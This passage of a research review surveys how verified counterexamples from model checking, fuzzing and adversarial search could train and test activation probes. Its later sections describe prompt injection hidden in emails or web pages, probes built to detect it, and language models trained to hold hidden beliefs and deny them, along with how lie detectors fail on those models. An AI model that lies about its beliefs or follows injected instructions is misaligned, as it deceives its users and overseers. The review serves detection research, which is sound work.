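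Policy predicate abstraction applies this idea to neural policies by including only the steps that the policy would take. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues explain in *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* that a path can then be spurious for two reasons. In the earlier model, which groups the invented taxi's fuel levels from four to eight, a path might show a taxi with eight units making one move and having three left, which is impossible whatever the policy does. Another path might show a taxi with eight units driving north, as in the false alarm already described. That move is possible, but the policy makes it only at four units.

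The taxi really reaches a state with eight units, but the step looked possible because of a state with four. To eliminate the second path, the tool compares these states and adds the predicate "at most four units", which separates them. Each round separates states that the model had grouped together, so the process must end if there are finitely many states. But the two states may differ in many variables, and splitting on one that doesn't affect the policy's decision is wasted effort. Vinzent and colleagues adapted *VeriX*, a method for explaining single decisions, to find the variables that do affect it. This sometimes sped up verification, but no version was consistently best.

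When outcomes are random, a single failure may not be a counterexample. If a specification allows the taxi to run out of fuel with a probability of up to 0.3, a counterexample is a set of failing paths whose probabilities add up to more than 0.3. The paths must also share a starting state. Two paths with a probability of 0.2 each do not violate the specification if one starts with eight units of fuel and the other with six, because no taxi faces a total risk above 0.2.

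Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extended the method to such cases. They proved that their algorithm always ends with a correct verdict, given enough time. In practice they allowed 12 hours and 4 GB of memory, and tested policies with two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. On 16 of 32 test cases, they narrowed the worst-case probability of failure to a range no wider than 0.05. This took 18 seconds in one case and about two hours in another with a larger network.

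They also translated the networks into the input languages of Storm and four other model checkers, which almost always ran out of time or memory. This does not contradict the results from *COOL-MC*, because the comparison did not include its approach of keeping the network outside the model and querying it for actions.

When this algorithm proves a policy unsafe, it builds the counterexample from the model's most probable paths first. The states therefore come from the most likely failures, and the dataset may omit rarer ones.

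Some simplified models omit real paths. Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, built a model from logged runs of a policy by grouping similar states, then checked it with Storm. They acknowledge that finding no violation does not establish safety, because the logs may lack the relevant steps. But they treat a reported violation as certain, which seems too strong, because a path through grouped states may not exist in the real system and the "unsafe" labels come from a learned estimate of risk. Such a violation is not verified until someone reproduces it on the real system.

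### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tool runs a program on many altered inputs to find crashes. Coverage-guided fuzzing starts with a few seed inputs. It changes one slightly, runs the network on it, and checks whether the output fails a test. If the new input exercises a part of the network that earlier inputs did not, the fuzzer adds it to the pool for further changes, even if it caused no failure. For the taxi, a fuzzer might reduce the fuel from eight units to four and then run the policy to see whether it still delivers.

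For ordinary programs, coverage usually means the share of the code that has run. Neuron coverage is the equivalent for networks. With $N$ neurons, a set of test inputs $T$ and a threshold $t$, it is

$$C(T) = \frac{\left|\{n : a_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\right|}{N},$$

where $a_n(x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$. The case for it rests on the analogy with code. A test cannot reveal a fault in a line that never runs, and a neuron that has never been active may likewise hide a problem.

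Researchers disagree about whether maximizing neuron coverage leads to meaningful faults. A line of code has a specific function, but a network's behaviour depends on the combined values of many neurons, and activating each neuron once tests very few combinations. Coverage can also reach its maximum almost immediately. If each input activated a random half of the neurons, ten inputs would cover 99.9% of them, leaving almost nothing to guide the fuzzer. A stricter score can divide each neuron's range into many intervals or give credit for values never seen in training. This restores the guidance, but it may also favour bizarre inputs whose failures have no practical importance.

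More recent work compares fuzzing with other searches but does not settle the dispute over neuron coverage. When Storm found no violation, Le and colleagues searched from the riskiest logged states, and they also altered familiar states to push the policy into less explored ones. They report finding more violations, and more varied ones, than fuzzing-based search did on two simulated control tasks and one insulin-dosing task. However, their search records a violation whenever the learned risk estimate passes a threshold, so some of the extra violations could be false alarms.

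Fuzzing guarantees only the failures that its test confirms. As Le and colleagues note, it offers no formal guarantee of safety, however long it runs. It needs neither a formal model nor access to the network's equations, so it can work on almost any system that researchers can run and check. But it needs a reliable test, and for a policy it also needs a check that the altered state can occur. For example, a taxi placed on a hilltop with no road to it would fail to deliver under any policy, so its failure is not evidence of a flaw in the policy being tested.

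Fuzzed inputs tend to resemble the seeds, since the fuzzer makes each one through a series of small changes to a seed. Guiding the fuzzer by neuron coverage adds a bias that is a particular problem for interpretability, because it selects inputs by their activations. If a researcher then finds that failures have unusual activations, this selection may be the cause. A probe trained to separate these failures from natural states could be detecting activation patterns that raise the coverage score.

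### Adversarial search in Go

Go has about $10^{172}$ possible board states, far too many for a model checker. Researchers can instead train a second player to beat the program they are studying. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo combines a network with a search through possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it searches before each move.

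The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights. Training began with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved, because a new player would lose every game against a strong opponent.

The first adversary persuaded KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. Against KataGo without the added rule, the second adversary won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans, and 72% at ten million visits. Amateurs could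 easily beat this adversary, so its wins came from exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than from playing Go better.

These failures are genuine because the adversary made only legal moves and the rules determined the winner. The win rate gives a lower bound on how exploitable KataGo is, but an unsuccessful adversary would not have shown that KataGo was safe. A lost game does not identify the losing move, so a researcher building a dataset of counterexample states still has to find the position just before the blunder.

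The method works on systems for which the other guarantees are far from achievable, but it takes a lot of computation. Training the adversary took just under 14% as much computation as training KataGo, which had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, but a new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. Another adversary used a larger ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

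For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The final KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defence, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks also beat this version.

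Most of these adversaries used a ring, though its size and surroundings varied. To explain this, KataGo's developer has suggested that the network probably has many separate flaws in handling ring-shaped groups, because these groups vary enormously and rarely arise when KataGo plays itself. An adversary would find one or two of these flaws by chance, learn to exploit them and have little reason to look for more. This fits the results of the nine rounds, in which KataGo learned to handle each attack but remained vulnerable to the next variation.

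A thousand games lost to one adversary may therefore all show the same flaw. Starting the search from a different point can uncover a different flaw, but not reliably. Tseng and colleagues trained two adversaries from an early version of the adversary that did not yet use the ring attack. One discovered the two-stone trick, but the other still ended up attacking rings.

| Method | Guarantee | Scale | Skew in the states |
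|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking of a policy | Exact verdict for the modelled environment | Up to about 1.8 million states on an 8 GB laptop; can query large networks | Only states the policy reaches before the outcome is clear; rare and common states count equally |
| Network verification | A violation anyone can replay, or a proof that relies on the tool being correct | One decision over a small region; cost can double with each undecided ReLU | Close to the researcher's chosen inputs, often at the edge of the allowed region |
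| Coverage-guided fuzzing | Only the failures that a reliable test confirms | Almost any system that researchers can run and test | Similar to the seeds, with a bias towards unusual activations under neuron coverage |
| Adversarial search | Real failures and a lower bound on exploitability | Superhuman Go programs, at a high training cost | Many examples of one or two flaws |

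## What have researchers seen inside policies on model-checked states?

A researcher who has model-checked a policy already has a list of states with exact labels, and recording the network's activations on each state takes little extra work. Yet only one study, by Gross and Spieker, appears to have recorded and analysed these activations. They examined a taxi policy using co-activation graphs, a method other researchers had developed for classification networks.

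### Co-activation graphs

The method takes a set of states $S$, records every neuron's activation in each state, and links each pair of neurons by the correlation between their activations. For neuron $i$ in layer $k$ and neuron $j$ in layer $l$, the link has the weight

$$W_{ij}^{kl} = \text{Corr}\big(A(i,k,S),\ A(j,l,S)\big),$$

where $A(i,k,S)$ lists the neuron's activations across the set. The policy's inputs are nodes in the graph too, so the same analysis can rank inputs as well as neurons.

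Gross and Spieker ranked the nodes with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. A node scores highly if it has strong links to other high-scoring nodes. With $N$ nodes and a constant $d$, typically 0.85, the scores satisfy

$$PR(n_i) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{j} \frac{W_{ij}\,PR(n_j)}{D(n_j)},$$

where the sum runs over the nodes linked to $n_i$, and $D(n_j)$ is the total weight of $n_j$'s links. Suppose neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, while B and C have a correlation of only 0.1 with each other. A then scores 0.46, and B and C score 0.27 each. So a high score means that a neuron's activity resembles that of many others. It doesn't mean that the neuron affects the action. A neuron that makes the taxi turn north could score low because no other neuron behaves like it.

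They also divided each graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with stronger links to one another than to the rest. Their algorithm looks for the division with the highest modularity,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(W_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j),$$

where $k_i$ is the total weight of node $i$'s links, $m$ is the total weight in the graph, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two nodes share a community and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the weight to expect between two nodes if chance alone placed the links. A graph with no real groups therefore has a modularity near zero.

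### The taxi policy on 12 states and on 206

Storm confirmed that the policy finishes one job with probability 1 and two jobs with probability 1. The states Storm explored while checking each property became a dataset. Gross and Spieker then split the larger dataset by how much the choice of action seemed to matter. They called a state critical if the policy's highest and lowest action ratings were at least 100 apart.

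| Dataset | States | Location of top neuron | Top-ranked inputs | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 12 | Hidden layer 1 | Fuel, destination (x coordinate), jobs done | 0.29 |
| Two jobs | 206 | Hidden layer 3 | Destination, jobs done | 0.25 |
| Two jobs, critical | 22 | Layer 4 | Destination, passenger on board | 0.25 |
| Two jobs, non-critical | 184 | Layer 3 | Destination, taxi's x coordinate | 0.23 |

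The 50 highest-ranked neurons differed between one job and two jobs, but the communities overlapped by about 97%. The communities for critical and non-critical states overlapped by about 93%. Gross and Spieker conclude that largely the same regions of the network handle both kinds of state.

The researchers tested the input rankings by cutting the top-ranked inputs' connections to the network and running Storm again. Without the destination and the job counter, the probability of finishing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as expected if the taxi could no longer tell which of four destinations the passenger wanted. Without the three top inputs for one job, the probability of finishing it fell to zero. These results show that the policy needs something in each group of inputs, but they don't show which input it needs or that lower-ranked inputs matter less.

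None of these verified states is a counterexample, and the study had no natural states for comparison. Gross and Spieker note that their analysis would also work on states collected by simply running the policy.

States logged from ordinary driving could well have given different results, even for a policy that never fails, because the model checker counts rare and common states equally. In ordinary driving, the taxi makes the same first trip in every episode, while a state from the second job occurs only when a particular passenger appears. If all 12 states of the first trip recur in the two-job dataset, they make up about 6% of it. They would make up a much larger share of a driving log.

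### How much can 12 states tell?

Storm lists every relevant state, so the correlations describe those states without sampling error. Sampling error becomes a concern when a researcher uses them to make a more general claim about how the policy finishes a job. Statisticians often convert a correlation $r$ to $\operatorname{arctanh}(r)$, known as Fisher's scale, where the standard error for $n$ independent points is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.33 for 12 points and 0.07 for 206.

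With 12 states, two unrelated neurons will show a correlation stronger than 0.57 in either direction about one time in 20. With 206 states, the threshold for the same rate is 0.14. A network of 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs, so about 6,200 unrelated pairs could pass the 12-state threshold by chance. Twelve states can also show at most 11 independent patterns of variation among the neurons, however many there are.

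The 12 states are not independent either. The first passenger's trip never varies, so the states are probably successive steps of a single journey. Fuel falls along the way, so a neuron that responds to fuel will correlate with one that responds to the taxi's position, even if the two neurons are otherwise unrelated.

Two of the top-ranked inputs for one job, the destination and the job counter, are also surprising, because the destination is fixed during the first trip and the counter stays at zero until the taxi drops the passenger off. A correlation with an input that never changes is undefined. If these inputs change only in the last state, their correlation with each neuron depends on how unusual that neuron's activation is in that state. The policy may well use both inputs, but this ranking is poor evidence that it does.

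The 97% overlap also needs a baseline, because both graphs come from the same weights and the larger dataset probably contains most of the smaller one. Two random halves of the 206 states might give communities that overlap just as much, and so might an untrained network. The change in the top neurons is equally hard to interpret, since a ranking can change with the data while the computation stays the same, as happened with the Pythia circuits.

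### Removing part of a policy and checking again

Researchers have to change something to find out what a policy relies on. *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) introduced VERINTER, which sets some of a policy's weights to zero, rebuilds the chain of states that the altered policy reaches, and uses Storm to recompute the probability of interest. In a collision-avoidance task, removing the input labelled x lowered the probability of staying safe from 0.68 to 0.25. In the taxi world, removing the passenger's x coordinate left the probability of finishing two jobs at 1. The co-activation study needed a result like this, showing that an input can be removed without harm, though the two studies may have used different trained policies.

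VERINTER can also remove connections between hidden neurons. When Gross and Spieker pruned the taxi network one layer at a time, they found no consistent relation between a layer's depth and its effect on safety. This is evidence about hidden weights, but the method doesn't record hidden activations. The pruned policy may also visit different states from the original, so the change in probability reflects its overall behaviour rather than its decisions on a fixed set of states.

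Removing an input has the same effect as always setting it to zero, which is usually a meaningful value. This makes it harder to interpret a case study in *COOL-MC*, published in 2026, of a policy that orders platelets for a blood bank. Under this policy, the blood bank runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 2.9%. Removing the input for the freshest units raised that probability by 1,048%, to about 33%. But a sensible policy that sees no fresh units should order more, which would make shortages rarer.

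COOL-MC may be partly responsible. Gross explains that it replaces an unavailable action with the first available one in alphabetical order. If the altered policy tried to order more platelets than the blood bank can store, COOL-MC might have replaced that action with ordering nothing.

The platelet study also found that an input's importance depends on the specification. Removing the input for the oldest units increased the risk of overfull stock by 37%, more than removing any other input, but slightly reduced the risk of running out. A dataset of counterexamples to one specification will therefore tend to highlight the inputs that matter for that specification. This policy would be a good source of such a dataset because nearly all of its shortages are avoidable. The best possible policy runs out with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. But the study analysed only inputs and actions,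 and nobody appears to have examined the network's activations in the states that lead to a shortage.

To find which inputs the sepsis policy relies on, Gross shuffled each input's values between states and checked how often the recommended treatment changed. In 93.4% of states, the most important input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. A search for mistakes would have missed this weakness, because the policy's survival probability is already optimal in the model. Gross then labeled each state with its most important input, as Gross and Spieker proposed in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations* (2025), so that Storm could check properties involving these labels. This showed, for example, that every patient eventually reaches a state where the previous dose matters most.

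Researchers can also give the policy a false input. The bridge maintenance policy in *COOL-MC* plans over 20 years. When Gross altered the year input so that it always indicated one of the last four years, the probability of a bridge failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. This suggests that the policy neglects maintenance near the end of the plan, when a later collapse no longer affects its reward. Gross also measured how sensitive the policy's output is to small changes in each input, averaged over 22,394 states. The output was most sensitive to the year, but the standard deviation was three times the mean, so the year must matter far more in some states than in others. Comparing the states that lead to a failure with the rest could show whether the year matters more in those states.

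All three case studies concern inputs and actions, not hidden neurons. Gross has proposed extending the approach by disabling one hidden neuron and model checking the policy again. This would suit the networks whose weights a language model wrote, because the language model also writes notes on what the neurons are supposed to do. Suppose a neuron is described in the notes as sending the taxi to refuel while a passenger is on board. If disabling that neuron breaks the rule about keeping fuel in reserve, the policy depends on it as the note suggests. Gross has not run this test, and the notes may be unreliable, since six networks entered the experiments despite not choosing the language model's intended action in at least one check state.

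### Explaining the states just before a failure

In *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, Gross and Spieker (2024) also worked with genuine counterexample states. They studied a cleaning robot that ran out of energy with probability 0.603, extracted the states in which its next action led directly to a violation, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to explain each mistake and suggest a better action. Making the policy follow these suggestions lowered the probability to 0.406, whereas always taking the policy's second choice instead raised it to 0.660. Gross and Spieker judged about three quarters of the first 44 explanations correct, but acknowledged that such judgements may be subjective.

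The language model received a description of the environment, the state and the action, but no information about the network. It could therefore explain why an action was bad, but not why the policy chose it. The method also works only for failures that can still be avoided one step earlier, so it would not work for the invented taxi's failures.

The co-activation study seems to use the same robot policy, since the network's size, average reward and training length all match. There, Gross and Spieker compared the states relevant to running out of energy with those relevant to changing rooms at the wrong time. The communities overlapped by 95% and the input rankings were identical.

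These properties concern real failures, and they hold only because each includes the policy's actual failure probability. But the datasets can contain safe states as well as failing ones, and the analysis pooled the two kinds. Both datasets also start from the same state and follow the same policy, so they may share most of their states. The earlier study had already extracted the failing states, and analyzing those separately would have been much closer to testing counterexamples.

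### Checking explanations against exact answers

A model checker can also test whether a language model is accurate enough about an environment to explain decisions in it. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) asked three language models questions such as which action is best in a state, or which of two states is safer, and graded the answers against Storm's exact results in seven environments. Qwen3.5 scored 0.85 on average, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.70, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 0.43, below the 0.51 for random answers. Such a test can expose false claims about the environment, but it can't show whether an explanation describes what happened inside the policy network, because it uses neither activations nor the policy's own decisions.

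The study is still relevant to counterexamples because it compares deliberately selected states with random ones. Gross and Spieker used the model checker's results to pick states that should be difficult. Scores were lower on the selected states in 75 of 220 comparisons, higher in 61 and tied in 84. The effect is small but statistically significant ($p = 0.035$).

However, 55 of those comparisons come from the random answers, for which no state can be difficult in the intended sense. Selection can still lower a random score because, for some questions, it tends to pick states with few correct answers. In a stock-market task, random guessing produced a best action in every randomly chosen state but in only 40% of the selected ones. A probe's accuracy could likewise differ between counterexamples and natural states only because the answers for one set are easier to guess.

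## Do counterexamples make better data for probes?

A researcher can use counterexamples to test a probe or to train one. The question needs a separate answer for each use, because counterexamples that expose a faulty probe can produce another faulty probe if they are the only training data.

### One shortcut, three datasets

Return to the probe for low fuel, which might read the taxi's job counter instead. Let $c$ be +1 when fuel is low and -1 otherwise, and let $z$ be +1 when the taxi has done many jobs and -1 otherwise. Each value is equally common. In natural states $c$ and $z$ agree 95% of the time, so their correlation is $r = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Suppose that one activation carries $c$ plus random noise of variance $s$, and another carries $z$ exactly. A linear probe that predicts $c$ by least squares gives these activations the weights

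$$w_c = \frac{1-r^2}{1-r^2+s}, \qquad w_z = \frac{r\,s}{1-r^2+s}.$$

With $s = 1$, a probe trained on natural data puts a weight of 0.16 on fuel and 0.76 on jobs. It weights jobs more because the job counter gives the right answer 95% of the time in this dataset, while the noisy fuel signal alone gives it 84% of the time. The table also includes a probe trained on balanced data, where fuel and jobs are unrelated, and one trained on counterexamples where they agree only 5% of the time. The accuracies assume normally distributed noise.

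| Training data | Weight on fuel | Weight on jobs | Accuracy on natural data | Accuracy on balanced data | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.16 | 0.76 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Counterexamples | 0.16 | -0.76 | 5% | 50% | 95% |

On natural data, the probe that relies on the shortcut scores higher than the one that reads fuel, so an ordinary test would select the wrong probe, a mistake that testing on counterexamples reveals. But a probe trained only on counterexamples learns to predict a full tank when many jobs have been completed, and it is wrong about 95% of natural states. Pooling equal numbers of natural states and counterexamples gives the balanced dataset and removes the shortcut.

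How much a probe trained on natural data relies on the shortcut depends on the noise. If $s$ is 0.01, the weights are already 0.95 and 0.045, and the shortcut hardly matters. The calculation also assumes that the counterexamples break the shortcut, which verification does not guarantee. A taxi that runs out of fuel on its first job and one that runs out after many jobs are both genuine counterexamples. The second does not break the shortcut, because its low fuel still matches its high job count. If every counterexample has low fuel, a researcher would also need to add states without low fuel to train a probe for it.

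### Testing probes on hard cases

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which give every word in the vocabulary a random label for a probe to predict. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that scores well must have memorised the label for each word. The gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task is a better guide to what the network has learned than accuracy on the real task alone.

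The same year, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen released HANS, a challenge set for models that judge whether one sentence implies another. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. Models that did well on ordinary test data often failed on such pairs because they relied on shared words. The pairs came from hand-written templates that determined the right answers, not from a search for one network's failures.

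*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a more recent baseline, similar to the control task, in which a classifier tries to separate true statements from false ones by their wording alone, without seeing any activations. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish translations, the classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing (0.50). Published probes on two Llama models scored 0.97 on the same transfer, so wording can't explain their success.

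A probe could still rely on other shortcuts. A well-trained model normally tells the truth and follows instructions at the same time, so a truth probe might be detecting obedience. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* by telling the model to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", so the true answer always breaks the instruction.

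Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a perfectly reversed probe scores 0. Of nine probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B, eight scored between 0.03 and 0.39. One of the eight scored 0.07 and was trained on simple facts, much like the probes that passed the wording test. The ninth scored 0.96, but it ranked answers backwards on an easier test, so its success here probably comes from the same reversal.

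These labels are exact because they rest on arithmetic. But the researchers wrote both answers and inserted them into the conversation, so the model never made the mistakes itself. For a more realistic test, they collected false answers that three models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. They sampled five answers without the character to confirm that each model normally answers correctly, and a person reviewed every item. These checks verify the failures, but less strongly than a proof would.

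Most of the earlier probes did well when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, but the instructions alone revealed the label. When both answers followed the character's instructions, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44.

### Training on hard cases

The reversal in the last row of the taxi table has also appeared in a real model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person and paired this instruction with existing statements labelled true or false. They counted the true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained only on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. Honesty and literal truth go together in ordinary data but always conflicted here, and the probe learned literal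 truth with the sign reversed. A probe trained on this data together with all the other datasets scored high on all of them.

Von Klinski and colleagues also mixed hard cases with ordinary ones. A third of their training data consisted of true and false statements, another third of negated statements, and the rest of questions where the instructions required the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to always answer "No" and asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The probe scored 1.000 on the bracket test when its training data included these questions and 0.105 when it didn't.

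That perfect score is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because they chose the added questions to break this shortcut. The character test is better evidence because it was not part of the training data. On that test, the score rose from 0.885 to 0.976 with both answers under the same instructions. Passing a set of shortcut tests still does not rule out other shortcuts. On Google's Gemma 4, one earlier probe scored at least 0.99 on all three of the team's shortcut tests but only 0.17 on the character test.

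The two teams labelled almost the same situation in opposite ways. When a model told to say false things makes a true statement, Ying and colleagues call it a lie and von Klinski and colleagues call it honest. Reversing the training labels reverses a linear probe, so the probe that scored 0.28 would have scored 0.72 under the other definition. An exact check can establish that a statement is false, but researchers still have to decide what counts as lying, and a probe trained on "verified lies" depends on the definition they choose.

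### Matched cases against random ones

The most informative comparison of training data concerns prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes that detect when an agent has just read such text. Standard training data contrasts those moments with other moments from the same attacked runs. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the standard test, but a classifier given only seven numbers, describing the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, scored 0.96 to 0.98. The probes' high scores are therefore weak evidence that they detect the attack.

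Kale and Vishwanath then added two kinds of harmless example. A clean twin is the same point in the same task without the injected text. A look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. Kale and Vishwanath changed only the data, keeping the same classifier and layer. The table gives the median, across six models, of the share of harmless cases that the probe wrongly flagged.

| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
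|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% |
| Standard plus random clean moments | 45% | 94% |
| Standard plus clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Standard plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Standard plus both | 16% | 9% |

There were as many random clean moments as twins, so the extra benefit of the twins comes from the matching, not the amount of data. Each addition mainly removed the shortcut it targeted. To check the matching, the researchers replayed clean runs on four of the models with the attack inserted. In 85% to 89% of pairs, the result matched the attacked prompt token for token.

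This is close to the comparison that counterexamples need, except that neither run in a pair has to be a failure. The label records that the agent read an injection, whether or not it obeyed, and the clean twin comes from an ordinary run. The study therefore supports training on matched cases, and counterexamples should help to the extent that they come with such matches.

However, in applications absent from the training data, the probe trained with matched cases flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probe. The same data also cut false alarms on look-alikes from 81% to 4% in familiar applications for a filter that reads only text, so better data can make a detector more accurate without revealing anything about the network's activations.

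### How many failures, and of how many kinds?

Verified failures may be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from one to ten positive examples. The probes performed better with hundreds or thousands of negative examples than with only as many negatives as positives. For the five best probes, the average gain in AUROC was 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared.

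The spam came from an existing labelled collection, and the researchers kept only emails that the model classified correctly. A researcher with five counterexamples should therefore also keep the natural data, though the injection study suggests that some of it should closely match the counterexamples. Artificial copies are a limited substitute. Using a language model to double the number of positive examples helped, but multiplying the number by ten or twenty made the probes worse.

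The variety of examples matters as well as their number. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how quickly probes for three properties improved with more data. For each kind of conversation, a probe typically made half its total improvement after 7 to 11 synthetic examples of that kind, whichever property it was detecting. How much one kind of example helped with the others depended on the property. In real conversations, a probe for high-stakes situations trained on one kind scored 0.87 on the rest, while a probe for whether the model had followed its instructions scored only 0.59.

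Counterexamples from a single search could easily be too narrow in this sense, as the repeated ring attacks in Go suggest. Checkervarty also tried examples from an adversarial search, which changed how good the probes became but not which property needed the most data. Language models supplied the labels in this study and people checked some of them, so the study is evidence about variety, not about the value of verification.

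*How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes to predict how much text a model still has to write, and the probes trained on natural language transferred better than those trained on synthetic tasks. When tested on other datasets, the natural-language probes beat a simple baseline in 29 of 44 cases, and the synthetic-task probes in 2 of 28. None of the 22 transfers from synthetic tasks to natural language succeeded. This is limited evidence about counterexamples, because the synthetic tasks were not counterexamples and output length is an unusual property. Still, a probe needs to work on the inputs people care about, and data built for a special purpose may not prepare it for them.

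### Can a better probe make up for poor data?

Sparse autoencoders might avoid these problems. Their features should already represent understandable properties, so a probe that chooses among them might need less data and be harder to mislead. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 labelled datasets. They made the task harder by using few examples, unbalanced classes, randomly flipped labels, or inputs that differed between training and testing.

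In the first two conditions, a simulated researcher chose a probe either from a standard set or from that set plus autoencoder probes. Adding the autoencoder probes did not, on average, improve the chosen probe. With flipped labels or changed inputs, plain logistic regression did at least as well as an autoencoder probe. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature responded mainly to the English words, although it had seemed to represent the phrase's meaning.

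Two of the datasets had flaws, and verified labels would have fixed only the first. In a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a classifier using a single autoencoder feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, although both were trained on the original labels. The second dataset asked whether a person or an AI had written a text, and a feature for punctuation scored 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. That shortcut would remain even if every label were correct.

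### Lies that researchers tried to verify

Verification matters in lie detection because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise. A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may repeat it with no belief either way. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models that earlier studies had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. This makes earlier results hard to interpret, including those of Liars' Bench, a 2025 test set on which two leading detectors often did little better than chance.

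Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models with hidden beliefs and kept only answers where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. Some models assumed that the user was a woman but denied it when asked. To check that the belief was more than a habit, the researchers gave the models other tasks that involved it, such as translating a sentence into French, where word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Models built on one base model acted on the belief in 60% of such cases, and those built on another did so in 78%. The researchers describe this as probabilistic evidence, so some labels may still be wrong.

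They tested a probe design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025, along with a new probe that reads activations while the model answers the question "Did you lie?". They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes had median scores of 0.85 and 0.81 when models lied because a prompt told them to, but only 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

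Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they retained some information. They ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, but the cut-off between the two, which the researchers had set on ordinary text, was in the wrong place. The published code for the original 2025 work also had a cut-off problem, because it set the cut-off using individual tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the share of lies detected in one test from 96% to 73.2%. Researchers who report only accuracy on counterexamples could mistake a badly placed cut-off for a missing representation.

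### A faulty probe or a different representation?

A probe that works on natural states but fails on counterexamples may have relied on a shortcut, or the network may represent the concept differently in the counterexamples. The models trained to lie may be an example of the second case. In the models with a hidden belief about gender, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 when a prompt produced the lie and did worse when training produced it. Cooney and colleagues think the training itself probably caused the drop.

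Probes also fail when moved between ordinary datasets without counterexamples. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved probes for correct answers between three question sets. On average, the probe on a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common answer. The probe on a Gemma model did worse than that baseline. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that a direction found on science questions helped two of three models with other factual questions but reduced all three models' accuracy on sentence completion by 11 to 27 percentage points. Researchers therefore learn little from a probe's drop in accuracy on counterexamples until they know how much its accuracy drops between two natural datasets.

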